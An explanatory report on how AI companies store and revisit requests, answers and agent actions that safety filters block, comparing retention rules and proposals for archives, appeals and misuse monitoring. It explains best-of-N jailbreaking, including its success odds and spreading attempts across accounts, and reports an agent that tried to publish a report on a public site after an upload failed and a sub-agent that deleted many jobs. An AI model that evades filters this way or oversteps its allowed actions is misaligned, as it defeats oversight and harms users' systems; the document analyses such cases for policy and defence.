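# Keeping and revisiting what AI safety filters reject

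## What AI safety filters reject and what companies keep

AI companies use automated filters to block some user requests, some model responses, and some actions that AI agents (models that run commands and operate software for a user) attempt. These filters apply rules that companies change over time. If a filter blocks a student's question today and the company rewrites the policy behind it next year, someone has to decide whether the question should still be stored and, if it is, whether anyone should judge it again.

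People disagree about keeping and revisiting rejected material partly on principle, since privacy and accountability conflict. But much also depends on what the company recorded when the filter fired and how long it keeps each part of the record.

### How a filter reaches a decision

A safety classifier is an automated system, usually a machine-learning model, that scores a request, an answer or a proposed action against a policy. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers produces a typical set of results. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it takes text or images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag. To turn a score into a decision to block, the operator picks a threshold *t*. The filter blocks an item if its score *s* > *t* and otherwise lets it through.

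The score is a position on that classifier's own scale, so 0.62 need not mean a 62 percent chance of harm, and a differently trained classifier might give the same sentence 0.35. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (harmful items that the filter lets through) but increases false positives (harmless items that it blocks). Companies sometimes set the threshold low on purpose to be surer of catching harmful requests, and the band of probably harmless requests that they block as a result is their safety margin. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls the filters on Claude Fable, the company's most capable public line of models, "intentionally broad". In biology, they catch a large fraction of the questions that Anthropic considers dual-use (the answers could serve research or harm), a category that includes toxicology.

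A flag, unlike a block, only marks an item as a possible violation, and the operator may do nothing further. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the overall flag for a first-pass decision and the category scores for audit trails or human review queues. It also warns that a model's refusal to help with something dangerous can trigger a flag. So a flagged item may be harmless, and the user may have received it in full.

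Many requests blocked on Claude Fable go to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback, so the user may still get an answer. According to its current guidance, Anthropic sends blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques to Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user that the model has changed. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Reviewing such a block may require much more than the user's own message.

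A rejection is something a filter blocked. A model can also decline to help because its training disposed it to, with no filter involved. That kind of refusal has no score or threshold, so nobody can calculate what a looser rule would have done; they would have to put the question to a model again. Anthropic says in its billing guidance for developers that both arrive under the label "refusal" and that a separate category field identifies the classifier responsible, so a log that counts refusals without that field mixes the two.

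### Outputs, actions and claims

The most familiar rejections concern text. A filter can stop a request before the model writes anything, or cut off an answer partway. For example, if someone asks for help testing a program's security, the filter might allow the request but stop the answer once working attack code begins to appear. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, tells developers to treat any such fragment as incomplete and discard it. If they do, the only remaining copy of the rejected output is any that Anthropic has kept.

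With agents, the filter checks what the model is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier examines each tool call (a command or operation the agent tries to carry out) and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier denied it. The report's text may have been harmless, but the destination was the problem, so a record of the block that left it out would make no sense to a later reader. Such blocks are not rare. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial.

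Filters also suppress factual claims. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check that compares a model's answer with a reference document and scores how well the document supports it. Here a low score, rather than a high one, blocks the answer. In its worked example, AWS sets a threshold of 0.85 for support and 0.5 for relevance to the question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that in the stricter of two versions, any information missing from the document lowers the score, even if it is a reasonable inference. If a bank's fee schedule lists a charge of $10 a month and the assistant tells a customer that the account costs $120 a year, the check would mark the answer down even though it is true. A claim can therefore fail because the document was incomplete or out of date, and somebody may correct the document later. Safety classifiers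 can also block a true claim because the information is dangerous.

### One blocked question, field by field

An invented example makes the later disputes easier to follow. A pharmacology student, revising for an exam, asks a chatbot about a standard antidote. The filter scores the question, blocks it and leaves this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Date | December 2, 2026 |
| Account | The student's personal account |
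| Text | "Why does atropine relieve organophosphate poisoning?" |
| Category | Biology (toxicology) |
| Policy version | 4 |
| Classifier version | 2.1 |
| Score | 0.62 |
| Threshold | 0.50 |
| Hash of the text | 9f3a…c7 |
| Result | Blocked |

Real records have some of these fields and lack others. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, which documents the output of its claim-checking filter, lists the action taken, the score, the threshold and the type of check. The refusal that Anthropic sends to developers gives the policy category, the model and a readable explanation, but no score or threshold. A developer who saves that refusal can tell what sort of rule the filter applied, but not whether the case was close.

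A company can store the fields in different places and delete them at different times, and the fields that remain limit what anyone can do later. If the company raises the threshold to 0.70 and keeps the same classifier, a reviewer can tell from the score alone that the question, which scored 0.62, would now pass. If the company rewrites the policy or switches to classifier version 2.2, the old score doesn't help much. Re-scoring means running stored items through a new filter or policy to see which decisions change, and it requires the text and, for some items, the surrounding files or conversation.

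If the company keeps only the category, it can still count blocked questions, for example to see how many toxicology questions the filter blocked in December and whether the number jumped after an update. A hash, which has a narrower use, is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. If the student comes back next year with a copy of the question, the company can confirm that this is the text it blocked, but it can't read or judge the question from the hash. Short, predictable questions are less protected, since someone could hash likely guesses until one matches.

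Anthropic already stores hashes this way to route messages. After a conversation falls back to another model, the company's system needs a record of where to send the next message. Anthropic says this record, which it keeps for about an hour, contains a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages themselves.

### What the companies keep

A retention period is the time a company stores an item before deleting it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal accounts, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers business customers and the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls a model. OpenAI documents its API separately from its consumer chatbot, which has its own notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google likewise has one set of rules for cloud customers and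 another, in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, for its consumer app. Microsoft describes its practice for Foundry, the platform on which it runs models from OpenAI and other developers. In early December 2026 the ordinary rules were these:

| Service | How long | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | All chats |
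| | Text up to 2 years, classification scores up to 7 years | Flagged chats |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | All traffic |
| | Text up to 2 years, classification scores up to 7 years | Flagged chats |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days, classifier results included | All traffic, for most functions |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | All chats |
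| Google, cloud customers, ordinary Google models | Up to 90 days | Prompts that Google logs after a flag |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or with saving switched off | All chats |
| | Up to 3 years | Chats that a human has reviewed |
| Microsoft, Foundry | No period stated | A sample of prompts and answers after signs of abuse |

Most of these rules have exceptions for legal duties, security or preventing abuse. Some models have stricter terms, such as the 30-day rule that Google reports for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its cloud.

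None of the rows is a rule specifically for blocked items. This matters because what a company keeps determines what it can find out later. Suppose the company in the example stored only what its filter blocked, then lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40. Questions that scored 0.45 had passed the old filter, so they wouldn't be in the store, and the company couldn't tell how many of them the new threshold would have caught. A log of all traffic would include those questions, but it would also hold everyone's conversations.

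Anthropic's two longer retention periods apply only to chats that its classifiers flag as violating the Usage Policy. It keeps the inputs and outputs of those chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Under those limits, Anthropic could keep the student's text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. For the last five of those years, it would have no text to show whether the student had asked anything dangerous. It could still compare the score of 0.62 with a new threshold if it had also kept the classifier version, which neither notice mentions.

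It is unclear whether those periods would apply to the student. They apply when content is flagged for a policy violation, but Claude Fable's biology filter deliberately blocks many questions that violate no policy. Anthropic does not explain in either retention notice whether such a precautionary block counts as a flag. If it doesn't, Anthropic would delete an API request within 30 days instead of keeping it for two years, and a personal chat would stay in the student's account until the student deleted it.

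An older version of Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* set a 90-day retention period for business prompts that might break its policy. The period is now up to two years. The older version also applied the seven-year period for scores to all products, without mentioning flags. The current wording ties that period to flagged chats, which narrows its scope, at least on paper.

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifier results derived from them, and OpenAI ordinarily deletes all three within 30 days. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Even for these customers, if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review.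 It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under one version of that arrangement, it may keep, and have staff read, only the content that its classifiers flag. This is about as close as OpenAI's ordinary documentation comes to a rule for rejected material, but it covers flagged content whether or not that content was blocked.

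Google's logging rule for cloud customers mentions only prompts, so the log may not contain an answer that a filter blocked. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google are exempt from this logging by default. In the Gemini app, Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have seen them, even if the user deletes them. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before outside reviewers receive them, which protects the user's privacy but would also make it hard to tell the student that the block had been a mistake.

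At Microsoft, an ordinary block may leave no stored copy. According to a post on the company's technical blog, the filter analyzes text as it passes through and does not permanently retain it. Only a separate abuse-monitoring system, which looks for recurring patterns, may store a sample for human reviewers. Microsoft no longer says how long it keeps that sample. Simon (2025), a customer, noted in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that an archived copy of the privacy page from September 2024 said all prompts and generated content would be stored for up to thirty days, and that this sentence had since been removed.

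Reporting a mistaken block can change how long a company keeps the material. Anthropic invites users to report wrongly blocked requests through its feedback button, and it keeps the data associated with feedback for five years, more than twice the maximum for flagged text. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years. A student who reports the mistake would probably leave a longer-lasting record than one who just rephrases the question.

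### The customer's own log

Many people use these models through another organization's product, such as a bank's assistant or a university's study tool, and that organization can keep its own log. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and are separate from anything Google keeps for abuse monitoring. Google turns them on by default for some types of request, and the developer can turn them off. When a business runs its own filter, its log may be the only one. OpenAI stores nothing from calls to its moderation service, and Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* states that the company's stand-alone filter models store no input text or images during detection.

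Businesses can also miss blocks by accident. Anthropic delivers a filter's refusal as an ordinary successful response, so a business that logs only errors would have no record of it. The business and the AI company may each hold a record under different rules, so one can survive after the other is deleted. A university might keep the student's question for years after the AI company had deleted it, or delete it in a week while the AI company kept a flagged copy for two years.

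### Four positions

There are four main positions on what should happen to a record like the student's. The first is to keep it, including the text, so that someone can later check whether the filter was right and correct any mistake. The second is to keep conversations for a short fixed period, blocked or not, because some misuse becomes visible only when investigators can look at several of them together. The third is to delete the text quickly, because a store of people's sensitive questions endangers them even if it was built for good reasons. The fourth is to keep a record of the decision without handing over the content. OpenAI proposes this with Private Safety Processing, a system it previewed in August 2026 that runs automated safety checks for zero-retention customers and relies on storage those customers control.

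## The case for keeping rejected material so that decisions can be checked

People who want companies to keep rejected material argue that once the text is gone, nobody can appeal the decision, audit it or learn from it. Everyone else has to trust the company, which both wrote the rules and applied them. Suppose the company deletes the pharmacology student's question a day after blocking it. If the student complains, a reviewer has only the category and the score to go on. An auditor who suspects that the filter blocks too many toxicology students has no questions to read, and the engineers building the next classifier have lost an example of the mistake they are trying to fix.

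Social media companies have been able to reverse many removals because they still had the posts. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020), a report on deleted evidence of war crimes, gives Facebook's figures for the first three months of that year. After users appealed, Facebook restored 22,900 items it had removed as terrorist propaganda. It restored another 199,200 without any appeal, which it could not have done if it had kept only the items under appeal. The report also mentions YouTube content that was restored two years after its removal. YouTube could not have restored it under a rule that deleted removed content after 30 days.

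### A locked cabinet for removed posts

*Platform Accountability Through Digital "Poison Cabinets"* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2021), by John Bowers, Elaine Sedenberg and Jonathan Zittrain, sets out a detailed plan for keeping rejected material. The paper is about social media and takes its model from German libraries. A Giftschrank, literally a poison cabinet, holds books that the authorities consider unfit for general readers but don't want to destroy. In the 16th century the Duke of Bavaria locked away hundreds of heretical volumes so that his court and its church allies could study their opponents' arguments. The Bavarian State Library later kept more than 2,900 erotic works in a cabinet that needed two keys, and didn't move them fully into its public catalog until 1967.

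East German libraries also had poison cabinets, largely for Western material, and many researchers there could almost never get into them. Keeping rejected material in a locked archive makes later checking possible, but whether anyone checks it depends on who controls access.

Under the proposal, a platform that removes a post would record the action, the reason and the post itself, possibly as a full copy. Keeping every removal would give the most complete record but may be too ambitious for a large platform, so Bowers and colleagues also consider representative samples and narrower collections. A platform could keep little more than tags and basic facts for every removal, and add much fuller archives for a particular election, crisis or new rule. An AI company could do the same with its filters, for example by keeping every question blocked in the first month of a new biology classifier.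 A committee of company staff and outside researchers would decide what to collect and would report its choices to the public.

At first the archive would be sealed, and only the custodian could open the records while archivists removed names and other private details. This period might last months or years, and decades for the most sensitive material. Waiting works when the risk of releasing material fades faster than its research value. The main example is false information about COVID-19. In 2020, releasing a collection of fake cures would have been dangerous, and it would also have shown the people spreading them how platforms detected the false claims. Once most people had been vaccinated, much of that danger would be gone, but a researcher preparing for the next pandemic would still want to know what platforms removed and how consistently.

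After the seal, a few vetted researchers could apply for access. They might have to work on site, or send statistical queries to the archive so that the posts never left it. They could publish their findings without the platform's approval, subject to the usual research-ethics rules. Bowers and colleagues would go further and let outside libraries hold the material, perhaps as a consortium. That would give the company less control over who its critics are, and it would spread costs that only a few large firms could afford alone.

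They describe how an archive could help show whether a company follows its own rules. Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside body, reviews some of the company's removals and issues binding rulings. If the board ruled that Facebook must leave up groups organizing protests against quarantine, it could also ask for an archive of everything Facebook later did to pages of that kind. Independent experts could then compare the removals with the ruling. Without such an archive, the board would have little way of telling whether Facebook had complied.

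Outsiders have already used a much simpler record to get mistakes corrected. Harvard's Lumen project collects requests to remove material from the web, which Google, Wikipedia and other sites share with it. *The Wall Street Journal* analyzed the requests behind links missing from Google's search results, and Google reportedly restored more than 52,000 links that it had removed improperly. Lumen mostly holds the requests rather than the disputed pages, but a reporter can usually still read a page online after Google drops the link. A blocked chat has no public page, so a similar check on an AI filter would need the saved text.

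### What could go wrong with the archive

Bowers and colleagues acknowledge the dangers of such an archive. Researchers need context to judge a removal, but that context can identify the post's author. Methods of hiding identities that work today may fail by the time the archive opens. A hateful post that someone wrote at 18, regretted and deleted would still be in the archive, which may conflict with the European right to have personal data erased. A leak could put harmful material back into circulation, and a large store of it would attract intruders. Some people might post vile things to get into the archive, which Bowers and colleagues call a "trophy" effect.

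The researchers are also a risk, because a platform has reason to admit only a few, and a small group drawn from elite American and European universities could be biased, unrepresentative or too friendly with the company. Governments might sue to open the archive early, and an authoritarian government might use it to find its critics. The first company to take part would also give the public proof of how much abuse it hosts, while its competitors would not.

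The paper's proposed remedies include regional archives, outside custody, and laws that protect archives from lawsuits and limit police access. A company can't provide the legal protection on its own. The sealed period is the most general safeguard, but it weakens the archive as a check on power. The paper notes that after decades most of the staff involved would have retired and their stock would have vested, which might make companies more willing to join. But few of the people responsible would still be there to answer for a bad decision.

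Something like a closed archive of removed material already exists for images of child sexual abuse. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft first deployed in 2009, compares new uploads with the digital fingerprints of known images. Roberts (2021), in *Abuse*, cites a report by PhotoDNA's developer that in 2016 a database of about 80,000 images led to the removal of more than 10 million, with no disputed takedowns. Roberts objects that the database also preserves records of people's abuse indefinitely, and that it is unclear whether the victims know. Someone who appears in a rejected item may have more to lose if it is kept than the person who submitted it. The same could be true of a blocked chat in which a user describes a relative's illness or a friend's crime.

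### Deleted war footage

Human rights investigators want access to material that platforms have removed because it can be evidence of a crime. In 2017 the International Criminal Court relied largely on seven videos from social media when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, whom it suspected of killing 33 people in Libya. Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should take such videos down, but objects that they don't keep them where investigators can get them.

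In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts that its reports had cited since 2007. It also published counts from Mnemonic, a nonprofit that copies footage from conflicts and runs the Syrian Archive and the Yemeni Archive.

| Collection | Items checked | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts cited by Human Rights Watch | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
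| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These shares overstate what platforms removed, since users deleted some of the items or made them private. They also leave out everything that disappeared before anyone recorded it. Mnemonic still has its own copies of the missing videos and tweets, so the worst losses are probably not in the table. A European war crimes investigator told Human Rights Watch that a post that people have seen almost always leaves a trace, because they mention it elsewhere and he then knows what to request. A video that a filter stops at upload may leave no trace, which may leave him without a case.

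Human Rights Watch proposes an independent, nongovernmental body that would work like a restricted research library and give access to investigators, journalists and academics as well as the police. *Digital Lockers*, a report by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, compares five models for such an archive. Meta has preferred to keep the material itself. In its *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), the company committed to a consistent approach to retaining possible evidence of atrocities, with the option of keeping it longer than usual. But it planned to explain the details to the Oversight Board in a confidential briefing, so outsiders would be unable to check whether it was following them.

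A later case supports the argument for outside custody, although no filter was involved. *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (Mazurov and Valdez, 2025) reported that YouTube had deleted the accounts and archives of three Palestinian human rights groups after the United States imposed sanctions. According to Dawn (2025), copies of some videos survive on other sites, but there is no comprehensive record of what YouTube erased. A company under legal pressure may be unable to promise to keep material, whatever its own policy.

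### Six months under EU law

European Union law already requires companies to keep one category of public content that they remove. *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) gives hosting services one hour to take down terrorist content after an official order, and Article 6 requires them to preserve that content for six months. Services that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content must also adopt special measures, and the duty to preserve covers posts removed under those measures. Services must also keep related data that would otherwise disappear with the post, such as the account holder's identity, login times and IP address.

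Article 6 allows the material to be used in complaints and court challenges against its removal, and in preventing, investigating or prosecuting terrorist offences. Lawmakers set the retention period at six months to give users time to start a challenge and the police time to examine the material. A court or the responsible authority can extend the period while a challenge is under way. Services must secure the material and may open it only for these purposes, so historians and academic auditors cannot use it. Article 6 therefore supports individual appeals, as do the complaint rules in the EU's broader Digital Services Act, but it is much less useful for studying whether a service applies its rules fairly.

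Removal is so fast that much of the checking has to come afterwards. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 62 experts on how the regulation works in practice. It found that services cannot contest an order before carrying it out, and that smaller services in particular are likely to defer to the authorities. It also found that many authorities prefer referrals, in which they point out a post and the service decides whether its own terms forbid it. Article 6 covers removals that follow an order or the special measures, so a service may not be required to keep a post for six months if it removed the post after a referral. This gap could be large. EU Monitor counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, from only six member states.

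This regulation doesn't cover an ordinary AI chat, because it applies to services that make a user's material available to a potentially unlimited public and excludes email and private messaging. The student sent the question about atropine only to a chatbot. Lawmakers could write a similar six-month rule for AI companies, but they would need reasons that apply to private conversations.

### From public posts to private chats

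Some of the reasons above apply poorly to material that AI filters reject. Historians can fairly call a removed post part of the public record because it had an audience, or at least its author wanted one, but a blocked question may never have reached another person. A blocked question is also rarely evidence of an event in the way that a video of an execution is. If someone uploads such a video to a chatbot and the filter blocks it, that person normally still has the original. A model's blocked answer or an agent's blocked action may exist nowhere else, but these are mainly evidence about the AI system.

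The argument that keeping rejected material helps check a company's power also applies to AI filters, and in one respect it is stronger there. People notice when a well-known video vanishes from YouTube, but only the student sees the block on the atropine question, and the student can't see whether the filter allowed an identical question from a medical student. The company's log may be the only place where anyone could compare the two. Outsiders can find some mistakes by sending test questions to a filter, which doesn't require storing anyone's chats. But they can't test a version the company has withdrawn, and they have to guess what real users ask.

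Appeals and audits require different material, and neither requires keeping everything forever. Because any user might appeal, the company would have to keep every blocked item until the deadline for complaints. It could then delete everything except a random sample for audits. If about 10 percent of blocks are mistakes, reviewers who read roughly 3,500 randomly chosen blocks can usually estimate that figure to within one percentage point, even if the filter blocked many millions of items. The sample would still contain thousands of private conversations, including some from people who would have refused permission if asked.

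Bowers and colleagues suggest asking users to donate material to the archive, perhaps through the same tool they use to report abuse. A chatbot could offer this option whenever it blocks something. A student annoyed about a blocked exam question might well agree, but someone who had asked about an abortion or a drug habit probably would not, nor would someone the filter had rightly stopped. The donations would therefore help in finding examples of mistakes but would be a poor basis for estimating how common mistakes are.

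The sealed period is harder to apply to material that AI filters reject. False claims about a pandemic become less dangerous when the pandemic ends, but a question about someone's HIV status can hurt that person for life, and instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous. The research value may also fall quickly, because a company can replace its classifier within months, and researchers then learn less about the current filter by auditing the old one. For much of what AI filters block, waiting would reduce the archive's usefulness faster than it reduced the danger. An audit would have to happen early, while the material was still sensitive, so it matters more who holds the sample and who may read it.

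## The case for keeping conversations for a limited time to catch misuse

Many people who work on AI security want companies to keep conversations for a few weeks because some attacks only become apparent across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Together, these questions could be preparation for a break-in, but a system administrator might ask either one for ordinary work, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has little reason to block them.

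A company that stored only what its filter blocked might not have stored either question. The security argument therefore supports keeping all conversations, but for much less time than an archive would keep them. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour".

Stolen accounts make single requests even less informative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who stole a victim's AI keys, the credentials that let software call a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The account behind such a key belongs to a real customer with a legitimate history, and often only a change in behavior reveals the thief. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise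 Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that these thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions another operation, with about 50 targets, in which one AI agent divided the attack among other agents and saved stolen credentials for later sessions.

### A thousand rewordings

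An attacker can also get past a filter by persistence. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping that one will pass. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this technique as a reason for storing conversations. If each variation independently has a chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* variations passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1 percent, an attacker who tries 1,000 variations has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

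| Number of tries | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If the filter becomes ten times harder to pass, the attacker only has to send ten times as many requests, which takes little effort if a program writes them. The formula holds only if the tries are independent. If some questions never pass, however they are worded, while others pass fairly easily, the average attacker will succeed less often than the table suggests. An attacker who works out which wordings come close will succeed more often.

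At these odds, 1,000 tries produce about 999 rejections, nearly all of them alike. Any one of them could be a false positive, like the pharmacology student's question about atropine. The student might reword that question two or three times, but hardly any honest user would reword it 900 times. If the company suspended an account after 20 near-identical rejections, the attacker's chance of success from that account would fall to about 2 percent.

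Counting blocks per account, without keeping any text, would catch a careless attacker, but someone could open 50 accounts and send 20 variations of a prompt from each. To connect those accounts, the company has to compare what they sent. Ordinary hashes can't show that two variations are similar, because changing one letter of a text produces a completely different hash. The variation that finally worked won't be among the rejections, so investigators also need the rest of the traffic to learn what the model answered.

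### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Claude Mythos is open only to approved partners, while Claude Fable is the same underlying model with additional safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of each, and the company added the two 5.2 models on November 9.

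Anthropic already stored chats from personal accounts, so the rule changed nothing for the student. It affected organizations with zero data retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode those agreements and that customers could not opt out. They could keep zero retention for older models by running the new ones in a separate workspace. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google keeps the stored conversations.

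Anthropic automatically deletes the material after 30 days unless its safety systems flag it or the law requires the company to keep it. The Decoder reported that flagged material falls under Anthropic's usual two-year storage limit.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and when those systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A tamper-proof log records all access. Eligible organizations can also hold their own encryption keys and receive audit logs.

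These controls should deter a curious employee, but outsiders still can't judge whether Anthropic flags the right things. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written in the summer of 2026 as both companies were announcing new monitoring systems, objected that neither had disclosed its specific criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its system's design.

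A narrower clause, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, lets the company withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model and then keep only flagged content. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. This notice would tip off a customer who was planning an attack, though it would help one whose account a thief had taken over. The clause might also fail to preserve the two questions in Houze's example, because they might never trigger a flag. A companion clause, Private Retention, lets OpenAI keep customer content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, but rules out human review unless the law requires it.

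### What stored conversations have caught

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many attacks it found only because it had kept the data. Anthropic came closest in an August 2026 report on the risks from its models. According to a security researcher's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has seen intruders use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data or employees, and it caught "several" of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

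That is some evidence that the method works, but it doesn't justify 30 days in particular. If Anthropic spotted each attack within two days, keeping conversations for three days would have been enough. For each attack, Anthropic could publish the age of the oldest conversation its investigators needed. Those figures would reveal little about customers and would help outsiders judge how long conversations need to be kept.

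Anthropic's published misuse cases don't show whether the new rule is needed either. They cover operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The rule was less than three months old at the end of that period, and Fable has extra safeguards, so the lack of attacks on it is little evidence either way.

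The clearest example of stored text being useful comes from a mistake Anthropic made. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company ran all traffic from its human feedback contractors without the filters that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people had access, and there were 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flags, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious chats, but it did have the transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 re-score them, which flagged 62 besides those from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only about the last of the eleven months.

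The same summary describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company wasn't logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several sub-agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company can't confirm this because it has no record to check.

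### Nothing for the user to appeal

Keeping conversations to catch attackers does little for someone the filter blocked by mistake. Anthropic keeps them for its own safety work, and its notices about the 30-day rule give users no right to have a block reconsidered. The student can report the mistake through the feedback button, but no one has to make a new decision in response.

The reviewers are also unlikely to find the mistake on their own. They see what the automated systems flag as potentially harmful, and a single question about atropine from an account with a clean history doesn't form a suspicious pattern. A person is therefore less likely to read a blocked question the more obviously harmless it is. If Anthropic relaxes its biology filter next spring, it will already have deleted most of the questions that organizations asked Fable under the 30-day rule this December.

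A company could use the same store for appeals by letting users request a human review before the 30 days run out. It would already have the text, so it would mainly need reviewers' time. The user's request would also give the reviewers permission to read the conversation.

### Customers who could not accept the rule

Organizations with duties of confidentiality had the most to lose from data retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted their use by its own staff. A law firm that puts a client's papers into Fable has to consider who might read them if a safety system flags them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that a central objection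 was who would do the reviewing. Many of these firms must limit who reads drug safety reports, privileged legal papers or nonpublic information, and they already employ people cleared and trained to read them. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, but Help Net Security cautions that these were large, self-selected buyers, so smaller businesses may have had different complaints.

The rule, which Anthropic introduced because Fable 5 was unusually capable, also deprived the public of an independent test of the model's abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, which are informative only if a model hasn't seen the puzzles before, so it requires a zero-retention agreement from every company whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5, but said it would publish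 results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

Any store of conversations can also leak, or a court can order the company to hand it over. In a passage of its August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and said that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

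Anthropic softened it within weeks. OpenAI previewed its system for zero-retention customers in August, and Anthropic announced one in September that stores conversations in the customer's own cloud. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with zero data retention for internal business applications. The usual filters still check every request as it arrives, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

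This concession is hard to reconcile with the word "essential". Stolen business credentials were one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping conversations, yet it has temporarily given up stored conversations from some of the businesses whose credentials a thief would most want. It may have decided that these customers posed little risk for a few months. If so, the need to store conversations for 30 days depends on the customer as well as the model, which supports something closer to OpenAI's customer-by-customer clause than to a rule for everyone.

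## The case for deleting rejected material quickly

Under European data protection law, companies are expected to delete personal information unless they have a reason to keep it. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organization to keep information in a form that identifies people only as long as its stated purpose requires. Lawyers call this principle storage limitation, and the United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU.

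The law does not set a fixed retention period. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its content moderation guidance that the right period depends on the purpose, and that companies must not hold personal information indefinitely "just in case" it becomes useful. A contractor that supplies an AI classifier may not need to keep a post after analyzing it, but one that handles appeals may need it for longer. On that reasoning, the company that blocked the pharmacology student's question could keep the text until the deadline for complaints, but would need another reason to keep it longer.

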